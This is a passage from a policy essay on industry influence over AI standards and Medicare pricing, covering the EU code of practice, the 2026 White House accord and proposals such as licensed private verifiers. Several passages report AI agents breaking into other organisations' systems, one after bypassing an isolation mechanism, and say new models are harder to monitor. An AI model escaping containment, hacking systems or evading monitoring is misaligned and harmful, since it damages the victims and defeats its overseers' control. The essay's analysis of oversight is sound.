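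The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's success, because many of the 28 signatories are small firms and the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A small start-up's refusal to sign would have mattered little to the Commission, but Google's would have been a serious embarrassment. The companies with the riskiest models therefore had the most leverage. If the drafters softened the text to win over both Google and Meta, they succeeded only with Google.

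### Missing energy data

The AI Act requires companies to keep up-to-date information on how much energy their models use. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that if the figure is unknown, companies can base it on the computing resources used. The code goes further and excuses companies in certain circumstances when data are missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a loophole in July 2025 and urged the Commission to close it when assessing the code.

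The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that autumn, arguing that a voluntary code can't override the binding text of a law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and to explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code "general validity" across the EU. Lagodinsky had proposed such an act so that the code would be applied uniformly. In spring 2026, The Brussels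 Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* still listed the inquiry as ongoing.

The energy exemption is minor, but the Commission's answer has wider consequences. CMS can accept 90% of the RUC's values and replace the rest. If the Commission must accept or reject a code as a whole, it will accept many flaws before it rejects ten months of work by 13 experts. A company that gets one weak clause into the text can then be fairly confident that the clause will survive. The Commission could have avoided some of this by sending drafts back for correction, since the AI Office oversaw the work from the start.

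### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. If the Commission can use these powers, they change the consequences of refusing to sign the code. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

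The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked how more than 30 companies complied with copyright rules after they hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Some makers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but didn't name the companies. A company that ignores a formal request can eventually face a fine.

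The questions about outside evaluators concern one of the points that industry lost in the drafting. Written commitments may not be worth much until somebody checks that companies keep them. Many companies published little or nothing about their training data in the year before the Commission could fine them, although the law already required disclosure.

A company that refuses to sign the code may still have to meet its standards. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so this is an informed reading but not official policy. If it is correct, the code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it, and threatening not to sign the next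 version will be less effective.

In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code, broke into other organisations' computer systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating the companies by October, but that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act applied. One possible difficulty is that the Act doesn't cover models used solely for research and development before release, although a company may discover a model's worst behaviour while still testing it.

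In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three think tanks and advocacy groups urged EU leaders to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The organisations also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

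## Company executives on American AI panels and the 2026 White House accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, so American panels have had no law to fill in with technical detail. The company executives on them could give advice, which the government was free to ignore. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, gave companies a more direct role. Six of them promised to control and audit their own models and to develop AI safety standards together.

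### The national advisory committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee has the firmest legal basis of these panels. Congress provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, according to a hearing document from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). *15 U.S.C. § 9401* still lists the committee among its definitions. A president can leave the committee idle but can't abolish it.

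The secretary of commerce chooses the members and must by law draw on universities, companies, non-profits and federal laboratories. Nearly half of the 27 people the department appointed in April 2022 worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic. The chair ran a non-profit and the vice-chair was a Google executive.

The committee writes reports and recommendations for the president. In its first annual report, in 2023, it urged wider use of the voluntary risk framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Biden's executive order on AI built on the same framework that October. This is weak evidence of the committee's influence, because the government had written the framework itself and officials had little need for a committee to recommend it.

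### The consortium at NIST

NIST, which writes guidance rather than rules, launched a consortium in February 2024 to help with its guidance on AI. More than 200 organisations joined at the start, including most of the large American developers as well as universities and civil society groups. Applicants described the expertise, software, data or other resources they could offer. Those NIST accepted signed a cooperative research agreement, the contract federal laboratories use to share work with outsiders.

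Members worked in groups on subjects such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. NIST's staff could draw on that work when they wrote guidance, which they usually published in draft for comment. Members had no vote on the final text, but a company with good test methods could give the staff a starting point, much as companies do in JTC 21.

Nobody has to follow NIST's guidance unless a law or a contract refers to it, as some laws do. Under a Texas act in force since January 2026, a company that discovers a violation through its own review has a defence if it otherwise followed NIST's guidance on generative AI. The act shows how voluntary guidance can acquire legal effects after the experts have finished it. It is not evidence of the consortium's influence, however, because NIST prepared that guidance with a separate working group that anyone could join.

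The consortium began as part of NIST's AI Safety Institute. It continued after the Commerce Department reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, the White House told the Commerce Department to convene the consortium to develop better ways of measuring AI systems.

CAISI's standing is less certain. President Trump gave it no role in an order on AI he issued in 2026, and a Commerce Department spokesperson wouldn't discuss why with Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter. If the White House gives the work to somebody else, the consortium that helps to write guidance will matter less.

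### Thirteen business leaders at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was the most prominent of the panels and the shortest-lived. President Biden asked for it in his October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and the department named the board's 22 members in April 2024.

| Sector | Members |
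|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 |
| Other companies (an airline, an oil producer and a defence contractor) | 3 |
| Civil society groups and think tanks | 5 |
| Federal, state and city government | 3 |
| Universities | 1 |

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia had seats on the board. Business leaders made up 59% of its members, a larger share than industry had on the European Commission's expert group. The department set up the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt such boards from the usual rules on balanced membership and open meetings.

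The board's task was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It produced one document, a November 2024 framework that suggested voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies.

Two months later, on his first day in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's order (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026), and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees. The board had no deadline and no agency waiting for its numbers, and the government gave up nothing it needed by closing it. A critic who had judged the board by its members would have mistakenly expected it to be very powerful.

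### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is also only advisory, but it now has a task that affects several members' companies. President Trump re-established the council in January 2025, and the White House announced its first 13 members in March 2026. Almost all came from business, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

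In October 2026 the administration's AI task force commissioned a report from the council on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity (including the protection of infrastructure), biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The third means that a council with AI executives among its members will advise on how far companies like theirs should answer for their models.

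The council's report might still be good. Huang and Zuckerberg can get facts about AI models that few academics can, and a council of scientists would probably have to ask their companies for those facts. The task force can also consult others and reject what it is told. But it has only 120 days under its charter, and Gold reports that it also plans to consult the developers. If it relies on a council of executives for the report and on their companies for a second opinion, it has no independent source to check either against.

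### What the six companies signed

The accord suited both the leading AI companies and the administration. In spring 2026, sources told Axios that the companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the administration was relying on voluntary cooperation instead of compulsory safety requirements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised that approach on the day of the signing.

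The full name of the 2026 accord is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the president's name for AI in general. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord with the president, but leaders of Microsoft and Amazon did not.

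The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
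2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies appear to have written much of the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Neither the companies nor the White House has disclosed who wrote the final text or what officials changed.

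Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted some of the accord's measures or promised to. A company gives up little by promising what it already does, though a public promise makes it harder to drop the practice.

But a company can have controls that don't work. In August OpenAI disclosed that the model that broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, had first bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, cites this as an example of safeguards failing at a leading laboratory. The accord's second and third layers address this weakness, so they are a sensible response to the summer's incidents, but how much they achieve depends on how independent the checking is.

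Meta signed the accord, though it had refused to sign the European code of practice. The simplest explanation is that the two-page accord commits companies to much less than the code's three chapters do. Meta may also have found it harder to refuse the president, who had invited Zuckerberg to lunch, than to refuse the European Commission.

### Minimum standards by January 31

The accord set no dates. Task force and company leaders agreed on the dates together on December 3, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the result on social media that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments.

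| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance |

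The White House has not announced who is drafting the minimum standards. In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which suggests a common text. In December, however, the White House referred to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That could mean that each of the six companies will write its own standards.

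If all six companies must agree on one text, the company with the weakest controls has good reason to hold out for a low minimum. Letting each company write its own would allow it to set the minimum at whatever it already does, but outsiders would at least be able to see which companies set stricter requirements for themselves, provided that the companies publish their texts.

Under either interpretation, the companies probably do most of the drafting. Officials from the task force attended the December meeting, but their role in writing the standards is not public. The White House also has not announced any role for NIST, although NIST has a consortium of hundreds of organisations for this kind of work.

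The short deadline also favours the companies. They have 59 days between the meeting and January 31, whereas JTC 21 took about three years to finish its first standard after the Commission asked for it. The European committee was much too slow, but two months leaves little time to do more than write down existing practice. The task force's 120 days run until about mid-February, so the companies could have their standards in place before the government has reached a view of the risks.

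The public may see very little of this. The companies have to announce a plan for their controls by the end of December, but they have not promised to publish the standards in draft or final form, and the White House has announced no public comment period. Even the RUC's values go through a comment period before they take effect.

### Choosing the auditors

Each company hires its own auditor, so presumably it also chooses and pays the auditor. Under the accord, the audit results go to the board committee. The White House has not disclosed who pays, what qualifications an auditor needs, whether officials can object to a company's choice, or whether anybody outside the company will read the audit.

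This resembles financial auditing, in which a listed company also selects and pays the firm that checks its accounts. But financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company didn't write, and Congress put them under an outside overseer after the Enron scandal. AI auditors have no such overseer. Proposals for licensed private verifiers would create one, but the accord doesn't include them.

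Another problem is that the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they will have nothing definite to audit against. If a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will be judging its own work. Otherwise the auditor has to accept the company's standards as they are, and can report that the company follows them without considering whether they are strict enough.

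Industry was also involved in an outside standard that auditors could use. In 2025 the start-up AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits, which Deutscher reports had input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The accord's signatories haven't announced that they will use it.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The board committees only "aim" to meet by January 31, the day the standards are due. By then, a committee could confirm that the company has hired an auditor and written some standards, but could hardly know whether the controls work.

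President Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard for somebody to come in from outside and examine them, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The difficulty is real, and it also led Medicare to rely on doctors. But the European code's commitment to outside evaluation suggests that European regulators think outsiders can examine the models. An expert interviewed for *AI+ Government* argued that the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself, because the companies have good reasons to raise alarms about them but also profit from advertising how capable they are.

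### From a promise to an obligation

The accord creates no legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The president called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, because they could lose their business after a serious failure.

Rivals have some reason to watch one another. A disaster at one laboratory could bring strict laws for all of them, and a careful company doesn't want a careless one to win customers by skipping tests. But they can all save money by agreeing on a low minimum standard. At the signing, Huang described the developers as "moving together as one", which competitors don't usually do when they are policing each other. Even the RUC's specialties, which compete for a fixed budget, were reluctant to challenge each other's values.

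Critics of the accord doubt that the companies' motives are enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was crucial that the laboratories' intentions match the public interest, and that incidents would become more serious as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued for legal liability and regulation because the public bears the consequences when developers race each other. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

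The companies' standards could still acquire legal force, most directly through state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they take account of industry-consensus best practices. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework. If the six companies agree on common standards, those standards could reasonably be called the industry's consensus. A company that wrote them into its framework would make them public and enforceable, but it could instead keep them in a separate internal document.

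The courts are a less predictable route. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. In such a case, a judge may have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and either side could cite the industry's own minimum standards. A company would have to explain any failure to meet them, but if it met them, it could argue that it had been as careful as anyone expected. All six companies therefore have a reason to keep the standards modest.

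Federal legislation looks more distant. The signatories accepted in the accord that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", but the president opposes new federal rules and Congress is deadlocked. A House task force had already prepared a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made the report's principles and proposed laws obsolete, and that consensus had been hard to reach.

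For now, the White House leaves the standards to the companies and has proposed none of its own, so researchers can't measure its deference as they can with CMS, by counting how often the agency accepts the RUC's values. If Congress legislates later, six companies will already have written standards and built them into their operations, and any lawmaker who wants stricter ones will have to explain why the existing ones aren't good enough.

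## Safeguards against capture and the evidence for them

The obvious remedy for a lopsided committee is to change its members. Other proposals keep the members but check their work with better data, a second body, or officials who can write the rule themselves. Very few studies have compared a committee's decisions with and without a particular safeguard, so most of the evidence comes from single cases and theory.

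### Seats and votes

The RUC added its two primary care seats in 2012, nine years before Medicare's large increase for office visits. The new seats are unlikely to explain the increase, because two votes out of 29 can't carry a two-thirds majority, and Chan and Dickstein's calculations predict little effect from reallocating seats. The increase was about 30%, according to the National Academies' *Improving Primary Care Valuation Processes to Inform the Physician Fee Schedule* (2025), but the payment gap between primary care and specialists narrowed only modestly. CMS lowered the conversion factor by 3.4% to offset the increase, and many specialists also gained from it.

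The EU-funded groups for consumers, workers and the environment have no vote in JTC 21, but they can influence the text. Because the drafting is confidential, outsiders can't tell how often these groups succeed.

Adding outsiders costs little expertise, but replacing insiders can cost a lot. Suppose that Medicare swaps a committee of doctors for a mixed panel that is less biased but knows less. (The numbers are invented. As before, the error is the mean squared error, and random errors are independent across services.)

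| Panel | Bias | Standard deviation | Error on one service | Error on the average of 100 services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 10 | 12 | 100 + 144 = 244 | 100 + 1.44 ≈ 101 |
| Mixed panel | 4 | 18 | 16 + 324 = 340 | 16 + 3.24 ≈ 19 |

The mixed panel prices any single service worse but sets a specialty's income much more accurately. For an average over *n* services, it is the better choice if:

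> old bias² − new bias² > (new standard deviation² − old standard deviation²) ÷ n

With these numbers, the mixed panel is better when 84 exceeds 180 ÷ n, which means for three or more services. Medicare sets thousands of prices, so it could tolerate losing some expertise. An AI standard is closer to a single decision, because the same text on risk management applies to every company that follows it, and no other errors cancel out a mistake. Removing the engineers from the committee that writes the standard could easily make the text worse, even if they are biased.

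The trade-off largely disappears if a neutral panel can get the same facts by questioning the insiders. That is a good argument for letting industry give evidence but not vote, roughly the reverse of the European arrangement. But in Chan and Dickstein's theory, specialists are less frank with a panel they expect to discount what they say, so some information would probably still be lost.

### Disclosure

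Publishing committee members' employers, consultants' clients, minutes and votes lets other people look for bias, though it doesn't remove it. Corporate Europe Observatory wants disclosure rules like these for JTC 21. In the United States, GAO and some members of Congress have pressed the RUC to be more transparent.

The RUC now publishes far more than JTC 21 does. After the RUC complained about the National Academies' account of its transparency, the Academies corrected the passage to acknowledge that the AMA publishes the recommendations, survey data, minutes and votes, but noted that it does so only after CMS has published its payment rules. By then CMS has already chosen the values it wants to propose, so anyone who finds a flaw in a survey has to persuade officials to change their minds rather than inform their initial choice. Publishing earlier would burden the RUC very little.

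Members still vote by secret ballot. The political scientist Miriam Laugesen, who interviewed members for a book, found signs of deals and coalitions between specialties, according to the Center for American Progress. Outsiders can't trace such deals without knowing who voted for what. Attending a meeting doesn't help much because of the confidentiality agreement. The organisers of the January 2016 meeting in Miami said they had limited room for the public, but one of the think tank's authors attended and found plenty of empty space in an enormous ballroom.

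None of the research on the RUC shows that its values became more accurate as the committee disclosed more. The better argument for disclosure is that other checks depend on it. For example, campaigners could trace how discrimination was moved to the optional risks in the European code of practice only because the AI Office had published every draft.

The drawbacks of disclosure depend on what is disclosed. Requiring consultants to name their clients loses expertise only if some would rather leave than comply. Publishing individual votes is riskier because members may vote to please their own societies, as Ejnes warned.

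### Who brings evidence in public comments

A comment period lets officials hear what a committee left out. The RUC pointed to this in its reply to the National Academies, telling Medical Economics that anyone has the same opportunity as the committee to make recommendations to CMS, that nearly 7,000 people and organisations did so on the rule for 2025, and that CMS has sometimes changed values as a result. The opportunity is formally the same, but most commenters first see a value after the committee has recommended it and CMS has decided what to propose.

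The best data on who uses such opportunities in AI policy come from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers gathered 13,698 comments sent to ten federal agencies, some of them through freedom-of-information requests. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, mass mailings and supplementary attachments, leaving 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against 4,813 passages they had marked by hand. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct, and the model found between 81% and 90% of those it should have found, depending on the type of citation.

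The researchers compared comments of equal length and adjusted for differences in how often organisations comment and how much evidence topics attract. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited them at about the same rate as businesses. Businesses mainly cited websites, which can include anything from a technical report to a company's own blog.

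Commenters also often cited their own organisation's work. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 56% did so at least once, and 38 accounted for 55% of all 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the danger of information capture through comments comes more from a few organisations than from industry as a whole.

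They also suggest that businesses cite their own research most often, but their figures don't support this. About 40% of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 16% for businesses. However, 64% of businesses' self-cited research had not yet been peer reviewed when they cited it, compared with 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and the researchers present the difference as a question for further study.

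A count of citations doesn't measure how good the evidence was or whether officials used it. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they cite found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate influence on final rules. So comment periods do bring officials evidence that companies didn't supply, but there is little reason to think they make up for a biased first draft.

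### Data from outside the industry

Measured times in Medicare have the strongest evidence of any safeguard, because they have exposed errors that the RUC's own review missed. The Center for American Progress cites a comparison with operating-room logs in which the surveys overestimated procedure times by an average of 31 minutes across 60 procedures. The National Academies cite another study, covering 921 procedures, in which 78% of the researchers' estimated times were shorter than Medicare's. These results seem to conflict with the registry study of surgery, which found errors in both directions. The studies covered different procedures and used different methods, which may explain the disagreement. The disagreement is also a reason for Medicare to collect times routinely instead of relying on selected studies.

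Collecting data on how long doctors' services take is slow. The Urban Institute's pilot for CMS covered just 60 services, using health records and direct observation. Many practices declined to take part. Those that agreed had to obtain approval from ethics boards, get consent from doctors and patients, work within union rules and train staff. The researchers still thought a larger study was feasible if someone paid the practices properly for taking part.

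Surgeons object that the length of a procedure doesn't measure its difficulty. In Becker's Spine Review's *Washington wants to fix the way doctors are paid*, Lorio, a surgeon who spent years representing colleagues before the RUC, gives the example of cutting through bone to realign a spine, where bleeding can hide the nerves the surgeon has to avoid. Another operation might take as long and demand much less of the surgeon. Lorio accepts that survey responses can be inadequate and that procedure times need re-examination, but wants data used to challenge doctors' judgement, not replace it. That seems right for operations, but less persuasive for an electrocardiogram that somebody reads in 15 seconds.

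Measured data could also hurt the doctors whom reformers most want to help, because an operation leaves a much clearer record than an afternoon spent coordinating a patient's care. Health-record software logs who opens a file and for how long, but it can miss a phone call that a doctor makes while typing a note, or work by staff who don't use the system. The National Academies cite a survey of 417 clinicians, three-quarters of them in family medicine, who reported an average of 176 minutes a day (median 120) on tasks outside visits that they can't bill for. As with the RUC's surveys, the respondents would gain from a high number, and the National Academies acknowledge that clinicians may overestimate.

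They also point out a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Timing an understaffed practice shows how long its doctors now spend on patients, not how long good care would take. Even perfectly accurate times would improve only Medicare's measure of effort. As the physician Asaf Bitton told Healthcare Dive, the definition of work leaves out whether a service is necessary, how well the doctor performs it and whether it improves anyone's health.

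For AI, the closest equivalents are government tests and incident reports. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 because it believed governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations. But neither Britain nor the United States requires companies to use government tests. European law requires the makers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the companies write those reports themselves.

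A numerical test isn't necessarily independent of the industry either. Under a Chinese standard for generative AI, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These limits are clear, but each developer compiles its own question bank, so a company could pass by choosing easy questions.

### A second body to review or replace the committee

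Several groups want a public body to check the RUC's recommendations to CMS or to replace the RUC. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended that CMS set up an independent panel to review the RUC's recommendations and collect data. The National Academies propose a new body to oversee the annual valuation process, along with broader data and a fuller account of what primary care involves. The Center for American Progress would replace the RUC with panels that include patients and health workers but consist mostly of physicians whose income does not depend on Medicare's payment levels.

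In 2024 Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bill Cassidy introduced the Pay PCPs Act, which would have created a new technical committee to advise CMS on relative values. The bill didn't pass that year. The National Academies (2024) were among those who answered the senators' request for comments. CMS's July 2026 request for ideas also covered "alternative governance and valuation processes", according to the American Medical Association's *AMA Alert* (2026).

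Medicare has never tried any of this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The nearest working example is the European Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, but officials there could compare the standard with a law. A Medicare panel would have measured times for some services, but it would often have only its own opinion of intensity to compare with the RUC's.

Members with no financial stake would be hard to find. Private insurers copy Medicare's scale, and employers often use relative value units to monitor doctors' productivity, so a strict test would exclude most practising physicians. Retired doctors and some salaried ones would pass. They might be excellent judges of an office visit but know little about a heart-valve procedure that didn't exist when they trained.

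A new body can also have its own leanings. Everyone who wrote the National Academies' report came from the Academies' standing committee on primary care. That doesn't make them wrong, but they were hardly neutral between family doctors and surgeons. The Center for American Progress proposes to begin by raising payments for primary care and similar services by 20% relative to certain specialist services. There is a decent case for this, since the country may want more family doctors, but it would be a political choice rather than one based on a panel's measurements.

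The RUC replies that its deliberations already draw on plenty of expert input and that it welcomes all credible data it can use fairly and consistently. Requiring fair and consistent use could exclude a great deal of outside data, because almost every outside source covers some services better than others.

Having a panel review the RUC's work looks more promising than replacing the committee. This would keep the specialists' knowledge, and the panel could focus on the services Medicare spends the most on. But the review would take time, and CMS already has only a few months between the RUC's winter meeting and its own July proposal. Either the RUC would have to finish earlier, or the panel would have to review old values outside the annual cycle.

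A new review panel would not affect the AMA's royalties from its billing codes. These have made up more than half of the association's profits since 2019, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group that wants to reform the RUC. The AMA might therefore resist the panel less strongly than it would new codes.

### Staff who can write the rule themselves

An agency defers less to a committee when it is able to reject the committee's advice. CMS has shown that it can set prices without a specialty's survey, most bluntly through the efficiency adjustment. In 2025 it introduced monthly payments for advanced primary care, ranging from about $15 to $110 depending on how ill and how poor the patient is. It based the values on data about how doctors had billed for earlier care-management services. These data reflected real behaviour much more closely than a survey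 answered by 2% of a specialty, though any mistake in the old services' values could have carried over.

Medical specialties can still pursue the money when CMS sets a price itself. In 2024 CMS began paying about $16 extra for visits that are part of a continuing relationship between doctor and patient. It meant the payment to reflect the complexity of such care, but any doctor with such a relationship can claim it. Societies for ophthalmology, urology and rehabilitation medicine soon told their members how to bill for it. The National Academies treat this as early, anecdotal evidence that doctors are billing beyond the payment's stated purpose.

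Regulators can make little use of their legal powers without enough staff. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, point to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after American aviation officials had relied extensively on Boeing to certify its own systems. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate and underfunded. The European Commission has not used its power to issue common specifications for AI, which raises a similar doubt about whether it has the staff to do so.

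The main difficulty is hiring, because a government that wants to check AI models has to compete with AI companies for the people who understand them. It also loses some of those companies' knowledge unless it keeps consulting them, in which case it needs enough expertise to tell when they are exaggerating.

### Independent drafters

An independent team at Harvard, led by Hsiao, drafted Medicare's original payment scale. A new public commission reviewed the team's work and recommended it to Congress. Doctors didn't vote on the values, but the arrangement kept most of their knowledge because they supplied the raw judgements.

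The weakness of relying on a research team was that it moved on when its project ended. The government never built a permanent replacement, so the yearly updates were left to the RUC. AI rules will probably need revision even more often than surgeons' fees.

The European code of practice also had independent chairs, who wrote the first draft but still had to worry about whether companies would sign. Independent drafting therefore seems to work best when companies must follow the result and somebody pays the drafters to stay.

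### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would create a new industry to check the AI industry. Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, first circulated their version in 2019. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, and that industry bodies with that skill end up making decisions that belong to the public, such as how much discrimination to tolerate.

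Under their plan, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then develop ways of achieving it and apply for a licence by showing that their methods work. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. In theory, the regulators compete on price and convenience rather than leniency, because each has to deliver the outcome the government requires.

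In one example, on biological weapons, a public expert group would license testing firms only if their work gave "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help non-state actors make dangerous toxins. The group would judge this case by case at first, and could add numerical tests as the science improved.

Competition among regulators could limit capture. Officials would have to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, and they could compare data from several sources. A regulator that lost clients to a lenient rival would also have a strong reason to report that rival.

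But the customer is the regulated company, which may well prefer a less demanding regulator. The two authors acknowledge this danger and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies were immune from liability for errors in their ratings and had no formal government oversight.

Whether a regulator gives in to the temptation depends partly on a simple comparison:

> Leniency pays if: extra profit > chance of losing the licence × value of the licence

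Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator earns an extra $3 million by being lenient with clients, and that its licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is at least 15%. If the government catches 30% of lenient regulators but revokes the licence in only a third of those cases, the chance is 10%. The expected loss is then $2 million, so the regulator does better by being lenient.

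The threat of revocation is weakest where there are few regulators. If only two firms can test advanced models, officials will hesitate to close one of them. Hadfield and Clark admit that a field with two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators, which is a serious problem for the most advanced AI. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easy for companies to switch regulators. Such rules help companies leave strict regulators as well as incompetent ones.

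The plan works best where the government can count failures. Car accidents are common enough to show within a year or two whether one regulator's clients are more dangerous than another's. An AI-assisted biological attack might happen once or never, even under the laxest regulator, so a clean record would prove very little about how well a regulator was doing its job. The government would therefore have to retest models itself, and Hadfield and Clark accept that it would still need more technical staff.

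*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could choose to have a private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model couldn't sue the developer for damages. The government would authorise and oversee several such bodies. Ball argues that a private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

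Companies that dislike the standard can stay out and risk being sued, so they will join only if they fear lawsuits more than certification. That gives each certifying body a reason to keep its demands modest. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government could presumably withdraw its approval from a lenient body. But if a body wrongly certified a developer, a member of the public who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud might have no claim against that developer.

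California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court. The bill didn't become law that year. Later, similar proposals call the certifiers independent verification organisations.

| Design | Must companies take part? | What they gain | Check on lenient verifiers |
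|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | They meet a legal duty | Government audits outcomes and can revoke licences |
| Ball | No | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Government authorises and oversees the verifiers |
| SB 813 | No | A stronger defence in court | Attorney general designates the verifiers |
| White House accord of 2026 | No, but six companies have promised to | Good relations with the government | None announced |

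All of these designs appear to let the company choose its verifier. A government could remove much of the incentive for leniency by assigning verifiers itself and charging companies a fixed fee. This would weaken the competition that is supposed to make verifiers inventive, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile for the few companies with the most dangerous models.

### The safeguards compared

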